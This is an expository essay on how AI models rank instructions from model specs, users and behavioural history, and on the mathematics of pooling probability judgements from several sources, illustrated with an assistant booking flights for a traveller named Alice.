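In the 2025 text, OpenAI ranks instructions mainly by who gives them. Nobody can override the root rules in a conversation. System rules rank next, and OpenAI can vary them by product or type of user. Application developers' instructions come after those, followed by users' instructions and then guidelines, which are defaults that users can easily change. Within a level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. OpenAI published a new version on 29 October 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) finds the hierarchy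 fundamentally unchanged in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

This ranking doesn't always put words above behaviour. Somebody has to give an explicit instruction to change a user-level default, but context or a user's history is enough to change a guideline. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing. So Alice's past behaviour can overrule some of OpenAI's written defaults.

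Alice's past behaviour carries less weight against her own requests. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. According to Mowshowitz, models should adjust to a user's history but not overgeneralise from it or let it override the details of a request. The request takes priority, and the history fills in what it leaves open. If Alice asks for a day flight to Lisbon, the assistant may use her old bookings as a reason to look for a low fare, but not as a reason to put her on a night flight.

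OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond specific instructions because they increasingly meet situations that the instructions don't address. But a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new document warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it may not treat that prediction as the user's own decision.

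Under an exception in the 2025 text, a model need not follow an instruction it suspects is mistaken, which brings back some weighing of evidence. Suppose Alice, who nearly always flies in the afternoon, asks for the 3 a.m. flight. If she mixes up a.m. and p.m. in 2% of such requests, and really wants to leave at 3 a.m. rather than 3 p.m. on 0.5% of trips, the odds are about 4 to 1 that she made a slip. The 0.5% figure comes from her bookings, so the assistant has to use the lower-ranked source to decide whether the higher-ranked one, her instruction, applies.

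Anthropic also places a written document above its training data. It calls *Claude's Constitution* the "final authority" on its vision for its Claude models and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with the document. If rankings rewarded behaviour that the constitution rejects, the rankings would be at fault. Anthropic concedes that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. It also has specialised models that the constitution doesn't fully fit. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A description of character probably leaves more cases to judgement than rules do, so applying it depends more on what the model has learned from examples.

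Neither company can make the document overrule the training data just by saying so. Developers apply written principles partly by having language models judge replies against them and then training on those judgements. If the judging model misreads a principle, the model being trained learns the same misreading.

### When the top source is unclear

Putting one source first settles conflicts between sources, but not conflicts within that source or doubts about what it means. Suppose Alice writes "no late flights", which could mean flights that leave late at night or flights that often run late. Based on her words alone, each reading might have a probability of 0.5. If her bookings are 4 to 1 evidence that she doesn't mind night flights, an assistant that uses them to interpret her words will put 0.8 on the second reading and may book a night flight. The assistant's choice then depends on her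 behaviour, even though her words were supposed to take priority.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec forbids models to let lower-level content influence how they interpret its higher-level principles, which stops a user from arguing a safety rule away. But those principles then have to be clear without lower-level content to clarify them, and consistent with each other. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz noted that conflicts between rules on the same level remained a problem in the February 2025 version.

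Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for such problems on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. They collected replies from 12 models and scored each reply from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of over 300,000 requests.

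Three language models then judged whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's document. A reply failed if the judges, by majority vote, found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five replies failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues argue that a clear and consistent document should allow at least one of five very different replies, so if it allows none, the fault probably lies in the document.

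Their examples support this for some cases. In one, providing the information breaks a safety restriction because it could cause harm, and refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions" because the user may be doing legitimate research. Under the October 2025 text, models should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict, but such a default would not help here because refusing is itself a violation. In another case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers count this as a violation of the principle that models should present any point on a spectrum of opinion, but the document also requires factual accuracy, which favors refusing.

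The researchers designed the requests to cause trouble, so the 9.7% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations. The OpenAI models date from 2024 and 2025, and the document dates from 2025. Models from one company may share a fault in their training, so when they fail together, it isn't always evidence of a problem with the text.

The judges' disagreements are more direct evidence of ambiguity. All three had the complete document, yet pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the replies. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, OpenAI's o3 accepted the reply because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it on the grounds that leaving out established theories was itself inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked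 such cases and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than oversight.

This means that pooling is still needed within the leading source, since three judges of one document produce three opinions that have to be combined. The results depend heavily on the rule for combining them. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a reply, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

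The document also leaves gaps. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested safer means of protection, while others only refused, but the judges passed every reply. A human rater would probably prefer the more helpful replies, so rankings can add information here without contradicting the written rules. Rankings help less with the homeschool curriculum, where they would have to favour one interpretation of the document over another.

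A model can also fail to follow a document that is clear. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how the models should behave. Each developer's own models served as judges, so a model had to satisfy only its maker's reading of the rules. The tests still found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Both studies compare written rules with replies, and neither traces a reply back to the demonstrations and rankings behind it. A violation could therefore mean that the rankings pulled the model away from the document, or that training never taught the rule well.

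Developers can try to make the top source clearer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec's preamble, which sets out its aims, helps to resolve ambiguities in the rules. Zhang and colleagues suggest using disagreements between judges to find passages that need sharper definitions or more examples. But the examples have to be hard. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have answers that several principles already support, so they don't show a model what to do when the principles conflict.

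## Which judgements of independence survive pooling

If Alice's instructions determine the judgement about night flights and her bookings determine the judgement about fares, the goal of low fares and no night flights gets a probability of 0.81. Linear pooling gives the same goal only 0.18. Fares and night flights are independent in each source but dependent in the linear pool, and that dependence lowers the probability of the combined goal.

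The word "independence" has several meanings in this literature. Dietrich and List use it alone to mean eventwise independence, which is about pooling each event separately. The case for multiplying evidence depends on the sources' errors being independent. Independence preservation requires the pool to treat two events as independent whenever every source does. A source treats F (Alice wants low fares) and N (she wants to avoid night flights) as independent if P(F and N) = P(F) · P(N). Learning that she wants low fares would then not change the source's probability for N.

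### The link that linear pooling creates

The bookings give F 0.9 and N 0.2, and the instructions give F 0.2 and N 0.9. Both sources therefore give "F and N" 0.18. The linear pool with equal weights also gives it 0.18, but puts F and N at 0.55 each, and 0.55 · 0.55 is about 0.30. For any two sources that treat F and N as independent, the gap is

P(F and N) − P(F) · P(N) = w₁ · w₂ · [P₁(F) − P₂(F)] · [P₁(N) − P₂(N)]

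For Alice this is 0.25 · 0.7 · (−0.7), or about −0.12. The gap disappears only if one source has all the weight, or if the sources agree about F or about N. Elkin and Pettigrew give the same exceptions in a theorem they trace to Laddaga (1977) and Lehrer and Wagner (1983). The link is negative here because each source is higher on a different question, and it would be positive if one source were higher on both. Yule recognised as early as 1903 that averaging two distributions can hide an independence they share, according to Pennock and Wellman's *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013).

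Geometric pooling keeps F and N independent. It gives each a probability of 0.6 and gives "F and N" 0.36, which is 0.6 · 0.6. Multiplicative pooling also keeps them independent in this example, giving each 0.69 and "F and N" 0.48.

The link may make no difference to a single booking. Fares and departure times add to a flight's score separately, so its expected score depends only on P(F) and P(N). The link matters once the assistant learns about one of the goals. If Alice confirms that she wants low fares, P(N) falls under the linear pool from 0.55 to 0.18/0.55 = 0.33. Given a choice between a cheap night flight and a cheap day flight with a bus ride that lowers its score by half a point, the assistant now books the night flight. It would have booked the day flight if P(N) had stayed at 0.55.

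Krasheninnikov and colleagues had a different picture of error in mind, in which a source that is wrong about one reward weight may still be right about the next. For Alice, there are then four cases:

| Right about fares | Right about night flights | P(F and N) |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings | Bookings | 0.18 |
| Instructions | Instructions | 0.18 |
| Bookings | Instructions | 0.81 |
| Instructions | Bookings | 0.04 |

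If a separate coin toss decides which source is right about each feature, all four cases are equally likely and their average is 0.30, the product of the pooled probabilities. Linear pooling averages only the first two rows. It leaves out the case most favourable to "F and N", in which the bookings are right about fares and the instructions are right about night flights. MIRD-IF simulates agents for all four cases.

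### The impossibility results

Laddaga raised the problem in 1977 as an objection to Keith Lehrer's proposal that groups combine their probabilities by weighted averaging. Laddaga thought people usually have theoretical reasons for treating events as independent, so a method that overrides their agreement must be defective.

In reply, Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, proved that only the expert rule preserves every independence the sources share. The theorem assumes that there are at least three mutually exclusive possibilities and that the pooled probability of each depends only on the sources' probabilities for it. It also assumes that a possibility every source rules out stays ruled out.

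The first two conditions already force the rule to be a weighted average, so the proof needs only one example that no real average can handle. Take four goals. One source gives them 1/9, 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9, and the other gives them 4/9, 2/9, 1/9 and 2/9. Both treat "goal 1 or 2" and "goal 2 or 3" as independent, because goal 2 has probability 2/9 and the two events have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 in one order or the other. With weight w on the first source, goal 2 stays at 2/9, and independence requires

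(2/3 − w/3) · (1/3 + w/3) = 2/9

The only solutions are w = 0 and w = 1.

This theorem doesn't cover geometric pooling, in which the pooled probability of a goal also depends on the other goals through the rescaling. *Further evidence against independence preservation in expert judgement synthesis* (Genest and Wagner, 1987) extends the impossibility to such rules. As Pennock and Wellman state the result, it applies when there are five or more possibilities, and it requires only that the rule apply the same formula to the sources' probabilities for each possibility and then rescale. Under these conditions, again, only the expert rule preserves every independence the sources share.

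### Why five goals are harder than four

Number Alice's goals 1 (F and N), 2 (F only), 3 (N only) and 4 (neither), with probabilities p₁ to p₄. Independence of F and N means

p₁ = (p₁ + p₂) · (p₁ + p₃)

Because the four probabilities sum to one, the left-hand side can be written as p₁ · (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄). Cancelling the shared terms leaves

p₁ · p₄ = p₂ · p₃

If this holds for each source, it still holds after raising the probabilities to powers and multiplying them. The rescaling constant appears twice on each side and cancels. With four goals that all have positive probability, every independence between two uncertain events has this form, so geometric pooling preserves every independence that all the sources share.

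A fifth goal can break the pattern. Suppose a developer splits "neither matters" into travellers who want an aisle seat and travellers who want a window seat. Two sources agree about fares and night flights but disagree about the seats:

| Goal | Source 1 | Source 2 | Linear | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low fares and no night flights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.106 |
| 2. Low fares, nights are fine | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.106 |
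| 3. No night flights, any fare | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.423 |
| 4. Neither, but an aisle seat | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.183 |
| 5. Neither, but a window seat | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.183 |
| P(F) · P(N) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.112 |

F is the event {1, 2} and N is the event {1, 3}. Each source gives F probability 0.2, N probability 0.5 and goal 1 their product, 0.1, so F and N are independent in each source. The geometric pool gives goal 1 probability 0.106, but the product of the pooled probabilities of F and N is 0.112. Independence now requires p₁ · (p₄ + p₅) = p₂ · p₃. The sources disagree about the seat goals, 4 and 5, and geometric averaging lowers the probability of any goal on which the sources differ, so p₄ + p₅ is too small. The disagreement about seats therefore makes fares and night flights dependent. Linear pooling keeps them independent in this example because the sources agree about both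 F and N.

### Factorisation preservation

Koliander and colleagues propose a weaker axiom, factorisation preservation. If every source's distribution over complete goals is a function of the fare preference times a function of the night preference, the axiom requires the pooled distribution to factor in the same way. Geometric pooling satisfies it and linear pooling does not.

This axiom does not cover the five-goal example. Goals 4 and 5 have the same fare preference and the same night preference, so any product of a function of fare preference and a function of night preference would give them equal probability, but both sources give them different probabilities. If the seat preference were instead a third feature of every goal, independent of the other two, there would be eight goals and each source's distribution would split into three factors. Geometric pooling would then preserve the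 independence of all the features, however much the sources disagreed about seats. This makes geometric pooling suitable for reward functions with a separate weight for each feature, provided the sources treat the weights as independent.

Koliander and colleagues list multiplicative pooling among the rules that satisfy the axiom, but it does so only if the shared prior splits into the same factors. Suppose the prior gives goals 1 to 4 probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so that people who want low fares tend to dislike night flights. Two sources with separate evidence both end up at 0.25 for every goal, with F and N independent. Multiplying the posteriors and dividing by the prior gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Each source's evidence is just strong enough to cancel the positive link in the prior, so the two together reverse it. Bayes' rule gives the same result if the sources are independent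 given the goal. The independence in both posteriors was a coincidence, and preserving it would discard evidence.

### Pooling networks of features

If an assistant's goal is described by 20 yes-or-no features, there are more than a million possible goals. Graphical models make beliefs about these goals manageable by drawing each feature as a node and storing only the direct dependences between features. A Bayesian network draws these dependences as arrows and stores a table of each feature's probabilities given the features that point to it. A Markov network draws them as lines without direction. Once the values of a feature's neighbours are known, the rest of the Markov network gives no further information about that feature.

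Pennock and Wellman asked whether the pool can keep a network that every source shares. They prove that the impossibility remains even if the pool has to preserve only independences between the basic features, and not those involving compound events like "goal 2 or 3". A rule that preserves unanimity and satisfies the rescaling condition still fails to preserve these independences unless it copies one source. Without unanimity, a rule can preserve them by ignoring the sources and giving every possibility the same probability, but such a rule is useless.

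Markov networks survive pooling better. If all the sources share one, geometric pooling preserves it, and if their networks differ, the pool needs only the lines that appear in at least one of them. Geometric pooling also preserves some Bayesian networks, such as one where a single feature influences two others, but it generally doesn't preserve those where two independent features influence a third. Suppose two programs each give F and N a probability of 0.5 and treat them as independent, and both features affect whether Alice would accept a stopover. The programs disagree about stopovers only for a traveller who wants both low fares and no night flights. One gives a probability of 0.9 that such a traveller would accept, and the other gives 0.1. In the geometric pool, the probability of "F and N" falls from 0.25 to 0.17, while F and N fall to 0.44 each. They are no longer independent, since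 the product of their probabilities is 0.20.

A network for the linear pool would generally need a line between every pair of features. The assistant can avoid building one by keeping the sources' networks separate, querying each and averaging the answers. However, Pennock and Wellman prove that some queries remain intractable in the worst case.

For Alice, averaging P(F) and P(N) separately and then multiplying gives the 0.30 that linear pooling misses. But when the features depend on each other, pooling each table separately gives a result that changes with the direction of the arrows. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, averaging two agents' tables for two linked events gives a probability of 0.30 that both events occur if the arrow runs from the first to the second, and 0.33 if it runs the other way, although the agents' beliefs are the same. Pennock and Wellman prove that every rule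 that pools tables separately has this defect if it preserves unanimity and does more than copy one source.

### Can somebody bet against the pool?

The main practical argument for preserving independence is that failing to do so costs money. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, imagine an agent who knows that a coin's tosses are independent and that its chance of heads is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent averages the distributions for those two extremes, which gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.13 and heads followed by tails 0.17. An opponent sells the agent a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys one for $25.50 that pays $150 on heads followed by tails. Both prices are fair by the agent's own probabilities. If the true chance of heads is p, the opponent's expected profit is

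−250p² + 150p − 12.50

This is zero at p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and positive in between, with a maximum of $10 at p = 0.3.

The agent's odds are coherent, as Kyburg and Pittarelli point out, so no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. The loss is a long-run average, and it disappears if one of the two averaged distributions is exactly right. Someone who thought the chance was either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, should start with the agent's odds, because a first head would be evidence for 0.5. The same applies to Alice. Suppose an assistant sells $1 bets on "F and N" at 18 cents for many travellers whose sources conflict as hers do. If F and N are independent across these travellers, each with probability 0.55, the assistant loses about 12 cents a bet on average. If half the travellers fit their bookings on both features and the other half fit their instructions on both, it breaks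 even.

Elkin and Pettigrew present a stronger version with a guaranteed loss. Bill and Sue disagree about a coin's bias and about the chance of rain, but both consider the two independent. Linear pooling makes them dependent. A bookie buys four bets from the pair, one on each combination of coin and weather, each paying $1,000 if it wins. The bookie pays the linear pool's price for two of the bets and a price based on the product of the pooled probabilities for the other two. The four prices add up to $947.50. One bet must win, so Bill and Sue lose $52.50 whatever happens. In Alice's case, a set of bets priced the same way would sell for 75.5 cents and have to pay out $1.

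The trick works only because Bill and Sue accept two different prices for the same kind of bet. If they had used the linear pool for all four, they would have collected exactly $1,000. The example therefore proves that a group cannot pool linearly and still treat the coin and the rain as unrelated, but not that it should give up linear pooling, since accepting that the two are linked would also prevent the loss.

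Preserving independence can lead an assistant to act against what all its sources support. Suppose Alice picks her own flights from a list of cheap night flights and expensive day flights, and the assistant only decides whether to buy an alert service for cheap day flights. The service gains her one point if she both cares about fares and minds night flights ("F and N") and nothing otherwise, and buying it loses her a quarter of a point. Both sources give "F and N" a probability of 0.18, which favours not buying. Geometric pooling gives it 0.36, so an assistant that uses it buys the service. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Philippe Mongin that linear pooling is the only rule returning a single distribution that never overrules the sources in this way when they all use the same scores. The agreement in Alice's case is not very impressive, though, because the sources contradict each other's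 reasons. The bookings count against the service because they suggest she doesn't mind night flights, and the instructions count against it because they suggest she doesn't care about fares.

### Which independences are worth keeping

Lehrer and Wagner respond to their own theorem by dropping the requirement that pooling preserve every judgement of independence. In their example, people assign probabilities to each horse winning a race. One person's probabilities for horses a, b and c may happen to make "a or b wins" independent of "b or c wins", but that person would hardly care, and would have no reason to want the group's probabilities to do the same. Lehrer and Wagner make an exception for cases such as repeated trials, in which people assume independence before they choose any probabilities.

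Dietrich and List likewise think a pool should keep only the independences that reflect how events cause each other. Kyburg and Pittarelli accept part of this reply: if the shared independences are only "numerical artifacts", losing them is no fault in the pooling method. Wagner (2009), in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation*, proposes pooling methods that preserve the epistemically significant independences in a given set of opinions, without requiring one rule that works for every set.

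So the coin and the rain should stay independent, but the racehorses need not. Fares and night flights are harder to classify. A developer may have made them independent in the prior only to simplify the calculation, and a shorter list of flights would have linked them anyway. The assistant loses little by giving up this independence if nobody had a reason to think travellers' budgets are unrelated to their sleep. There is a much better case for keeping it in the prior if data on many travellers supported it.

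Even then, the link in the linear pool may be correct, because it can be a claim about the sources rather than about travellers. Linear pooling fits the case where one source is wrong about everything. In that case, if Alice confirms that she wants low fares, the probability that the bookings are the good source rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. The bookings suggest that she doesn't mind night flights, so P(N) should fall. Bayes' rule gives 0.33, the same as the linear pool.

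Kyburg and Pittarelli describe a case in which one answer casts doubt on another. Two professors are asked whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether he is an extraterrestrial. One gives New Jersey a probability of 0.85 and is certain that Nixon is human. The other gives New Jersey 0.9 and is certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. This certainty seems a good reason to ignore the second professor about New Jersey too. But Kyburg and Pittarelli add that people who believe in extraterrestrials may be quite reliable about where the celebrities they suspect of being extraterrestrials live.

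How far an error spreads within a source can be expressed as a number. Let s be the probability that the same source is right about both fares and night flights, and suppose that each source is equally likely to be right about either. Averaging the rows of the earlier table gives

P(F and N) = 0.18 · s + 0.425 · (1 − s)

At s = 1 this equals 0.18, the same as in the linear pool. At s = 0.5 it is 0.30 and the link disappears, and below 0.5 the link becomes positive. An assistant could estimate s from earlier travellers whose sources conflicted and who later confirmed both preferences. It would count how often the source that was right about fares was also right about night flights.

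## Whether new evidence should come before or after pooling

Suppose Alice ranks pairs of flights that differ only in when they leave, and her answers establish that she wants to avoid night flights (N). The assistant can either pool the beliefs from her bookings and her instructions and then update the pooled belief on N, or update each belief on N first and then pool them.

With linear pooling and equal weights, the order changes the conclusion about fares. The pool gives N a probability of 0.55 and "F and N" a probability of 0.18, so updating the pool on N gives P(F) = 0.18/0.55 = 0.33. If the sources are updated on N first, their probabilities for F stay at 0.9 and 0.2, because F and N are independent under each source, and the pooled P(F) is 0.55. Geometric pooling gives P(F) = 0.60 in either order.

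External Bayesianity requires that updating on new evidence before pooling give the same result as updating after it, when every source receives the evidence. Dietrich and List argue that otherwise anyone who controls the timing could steer the result. A booking site that earns more from expensive flights would want Alice's ranking to arrive after pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew add a legal example, in which a company's board is liable for an injury if its collective probability of that injury was above some threshold. Under a rule that violates External Bayesianity, the board's liability could depend on whether pooling or updating came first.

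### Why geometric pooling passes

Let L(g) be the likelihood of the new evidence under goal g. If we update both sources' distributions before pooling them geometrically with weights w₁ and w₂, the pooled distribution contains the factor L(g)^(w₁ + w₂), as in the earlier case of two programs that read one message. If we update after pooling, it contains the factor L(g). The two orders agree for every possible L only if w₁ + w₂ = 1.

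Suppose Alice gives one noisy answer, which has probability 0.9 if she minds night flights (N) and 0.5 if she doesn't. The answer favors N by 1.8 to 1. The geometric pool's odds on N rise from 1.5 to 2.7 (a probability of 0.73), whether the update comes before or after pooling. Multiplicative pooling gives each source a weight of 1, so the weights sum to two. Its odds on N rise from 2.25 to 4.05 (a probability of 0.80) if the pool updates, but to 7.29 (0.88) if each source updates first, because the answer then counts twice.

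Double counting does no harm when the evidence rules out some goals and does not favor any of the others. L is then 0 for the goals ruled out and 1 for the rest, so squaring it changes nothing. Elkin and Pettigrew define external Bayesianity only for this kind of evidence, so multiplicative pooling also satisfies their definition.

In *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, Genest proves that under certain regularity conditions, geometric pooling with weights that sum to one is the only externally Bayesian rule. Dietrich and List find these conditions technical and not very compelling in themselves. Without them, some rules whose weights vary with the sources' beliefs are also externally Bayesian.

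### Madansky's theorem and Raiffa's weights

Let E be an event that the evidence shows to be true, and let X be any other event. Updating the linear pool on E gives

P(X | E) = [w₁ · P₁(E) · P₁(X | E) + w₂ · P₂(E) · P₂(X | E)] / [w₁ · P₁(E) + w₂ · P₂(E)]

This is still a weighted average of the sources' updated beliefs, but each weight has changed to

wₖ′ = wₖ · Pₖ(E) / [w₁ · P₁(E) + w₂ · P₂(E)]

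Elkin and Pettigrew credit this result to Raiffa (1968). Each source's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave to the evidence, rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The bookings gave N a probability of 0.2 and the instructions gave it 0.9, so weights of 0.5 each become 0.18 for the bookings and 0.82 for the instructions. An assistant that updates the sources first and then pools them with these weights gets 0.18 · 0.9 + 0.82 · 0.2 = 0.33, the same as when it pools first.

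If the weights stay fixed, pooling first and updating first differ by

w₁ · w₂ · [P₁(E) − P₂(E)] · [P₁(X | E) − P₂(X | E)] / [w₁ · P₁(E) + w₂ · P₂(E)]

For Alice this is 0.25 · (−0.7) · 0.7 / 0.55 = −0.22, the gap between 0.55 and 0.33. Madansky proved in 1964 that the gap is zero only if one source has all the weight, or if the sources agree on either the probability of E or the probability of X given E. The expert rule is therefore the only linear rule that leaves no gap whatever the sources believe.

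Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, use the case where the sources agree about E. In their example, three people all give a probability of 0.7 to the claim that an ageing population is straining healthcare and pensions, but disagree about whether the country needs new policies to attract skilled immigrants. If they learn that the claim is true, linear pooling gives a probability of 0.67 that the country needs such policies, whether they pool before or after learning this. The group can keep learning this way as long as the evidence concerns only claims on which its members already agreed. This is little help with Alice, because the assistant has most reason to ask her about questions on which her bookings and her words disagree.

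### Whether the weights ought to shift

Elkin and Pettigrew argue that the mistake is keeping the weights fixed. For example, two equally expert people, Daniel and Fang, are at a horse race. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They then read in a newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better track record, so his opinion about today's race should get more weight than Fang's. Raiffa's formula makes this change, but external Bayesianity rules it out.

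The argument fits linear pooling if each weight is interpreted as the probability that a source is right, because Bayes' rule then changes the weights by Raiffa's formula. But this change is correct only if a source's errors on different questions are correlated. The same condition applies to the link between fares and night flights in the linear pool. If a separate coin toss decided which source was right about each question, the right answer would be 0.55, which the assistant gets by updating before pooling and keeping the weights fixed.

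Raiffa's formula can also lower a source's weight too much. If the bookings had given N a probability of one in a million, their weight would fall to about one in a million on every question, including fares. A single overconfident assumption in the program that reads the bookings would be enough to cause this.

Dietrich (2016), in *A Theory Of Bayesian Groups*, criticizes averaging much more harshly, calling its failure to follow Bayes' rule a "death penalty" for anyone who accepts the Bayesian approach. One of Dietrich's reasons is that a bookmaker can exploit a group that does not update its pooled beliefs by that rule. This objection assumes one fixed pooling rule. An assistant that uses Raiffa's weights updates its pooled belief by Bayes' rule, so a bookmaker cannot exploit it in this way, but it has to store the current weights along with the sources' beliefs.

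### Evidence that only one source receives

Alice's next message goes only to the program that reads her messages. Individualwise Bayesianity requires that private evidence like this lead to the same pooled result whether that program updates on it before pooling or the pooled distribution is updated on it afterwards.

Geometric pooling fails this test. Suppose the message is evidence of 4 to 1 against low fares, and the geometric pool's odds on F start at 1.5. Updating the pool on the message lowers its odds to 0.375, so P(F) is 0.27. Updating the program first lowers the program's odds by a factor of four, but because the program has a weight of one half, the pool's odds fall only by a factor of two, to 0.75, so P(F) is 0.43. Multiplicative pooling gives 0.36 in either order.

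Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules pass. They assume that every source gives every goal a positive probability. Let U be the uniform distribution, which gives all goals the same probability, and let P₀ be the pool when both sources hold U. Updating U on a likelihood function L produces a distribution proportional to L. A source can therefore get from U to any distribution P₁ by taking in evidence whose likelihood function is P₁ itself. The proof uses this fact once for each source:

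1. Start with both sources at U, and let the first source move to P₁. By the axiom, the pool must change as if it had taken in the same evidence, so it becomes proportional to P₀ · P₁.
2. Let the second source move from U to P₂. By the axiom again, the pool becomes proportional to P₀ · P₁ · P₂.

Any rule that satisfies the axiom is therefore a product of the sources' distributions and a fixed function P₀. Conversely, every such product satisfies it, because L enters the product once whether it multiplies P₁, P₂ or the pool.

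If the sources share a prior p, P₀ is proportional to 1/p, the correction that Bayes' rule gave earlier. For sources with different priors p₁ and p₂, Dietrich and List suggest a hybrid:

P(g) ∝ √(p₁(g) · p₂(g)) · [P₁(g) / p₁(g)] · [P₂(g) / p₂(g)]

It averages the priors geometrically, because they rest on shared background information, and multiplies the private evidence.

The hybrid can also handle Alice's noisy answer about night flights when both programs have read it. The assistant treats the answer as part of the background, so the priors already include its factor of 1.8. The bookings then multiply the odds by 1/4 and the instructions multiply them by 9, giving odds of 4.05 to 1 and a probability of 0.80. If the programs had read two different answers, each with a factor of 1.8 and independent given her goal, the correct probability would be 0.88. The reports are identical in the two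 cases, so the assistant has to know which answers each program read.

### Dietrich's six kinds of Bayesian group

Dietrich distinguishes six versions of the requirement that a group follow Bayes' rule. They differ in how many members learn the evidence and in whether the evidence is an event to which the group assigns a probability. When the pool covers Alice's goals, "Alice minds night flights" is such an event, but her click on one of two flights is not. The pool can therefore represent the click only by its likelihood under each goal.

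The table shows the weights that each version allows in the formula k · P₁(g)^w₁ · P₂(g)^w₂, where the weights need not sum to one. Most of the results also assume that the pool is uniform if every source is, and that small changes in the sources' beliefs cause only small changes in the pool.

| Evidence | Every source learns it | One source learns it | Any number of sources may learn it |
|---|---|---|---|
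| An event in the pool | At least one weight is positive | All weights are positive | All weights are positive |
| Any likelihood function | Weights sum to one | Every weight is one | No rule works |

For an event, the size of a positive weight doesn't matter, because zero and one stay the same when raised to any positive power. If only the bookings program learns N for certain, geometric pooling gives N a probability of 1, while linear pooling gives it 0.95, the average of 1 and 0.9. Dietrich assumes that one member's certainty rests on definitive evidence, so the group should adopt it. Adopting it is reasonable for a confirmed fact but risky if the program is certain because its model of Alice is wrong.

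The bottom row contains the conflict between shared and private evidence. With more than one source, the weights cannot each equal one and also sum to one. Dietrich attributes this conflict to the limited range of events that the group considers. In Dietrich's example, a group has probabilities for the weather but none for what the radio will forecast, so it cannot treat a forecast as an event. An assistant could avoid the problem by including every answer Alice might give in the distributions it pools. But each source would then have to supply a probability for every answer under every goal, and pooling was meant to avoid much of that work. The top row also allows almost any positive weights, so passing that test would not determine which weights the assistant should use.

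### The order in which an assistant consults its sources

An assistant could start with its own belief and revise it after each source's report, without waiting for all of them. Gardiner objects that when you average with one peer after another, the result depends on the order in which you meet them. Suppose the assistant starts with P(F) = 0.5 and moves halfway towards each report. If it hears 0.9 from the bookings and then 0.2 from the instructions, it ends at 0.45. In the other order it ends at 0.63, because the latest report always gets half the weight. If the second report got a weight of one third instead, the order wouldn't matter, but the assistant would have to keep count of the reports.

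Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, study the harder case in which the reports concern different questions. After pooling its belief about one event with a report, the agent adjusts its other beliefs by Jeffrey conditionalization. If the new probability of E is x, the new probability of any event H is

P(H | E) · x + P(H | not E) · (1 − x)

Their worked example applies directly to Alice. The assistant gives her four possible goals (both F and N, F only, N only, neither) probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. One program reports P(F) = 0.8 and another reports P(N) = 0.6. Multiplying the assistant's probabilities by the reported ones and rescaling gives 18/29, 4/29, 3/29 and 4/29, whichever report comes first. With equal-weight averaging, the probability that she wants both is 0.46 if the fares report comes first and 0.48 if it comes second.

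Order is irrelevant only if a report changes the odds by the same factor whenever it arrives. With multiplication, a report of 0.8 always multiplies the odds by four. With averaging, the same report multiplies them by 2.25 if the assistant's own probability is 0.4, but by 2.16 if an earlier report has already raised that probability to 0.42.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplication is the only rule that guarantees this, given four conditions. If one belief is higher than another, it must stay higher after each is pooled with a report of one half. Two beliefs of one half must pool to one half. Small changes in a belief must not cause jumps in the result, and swapping the two beliefs must not change it. They accept that the last condition fails when one party is better informed, so the theorem doesn't cover a case in which Alice's words deserve more weight than her bookings.

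Their formula also leaves out the division by a shared prior, so it counts that prior twice unless the prior is uniform.

### Shared and private feedback in reward learning

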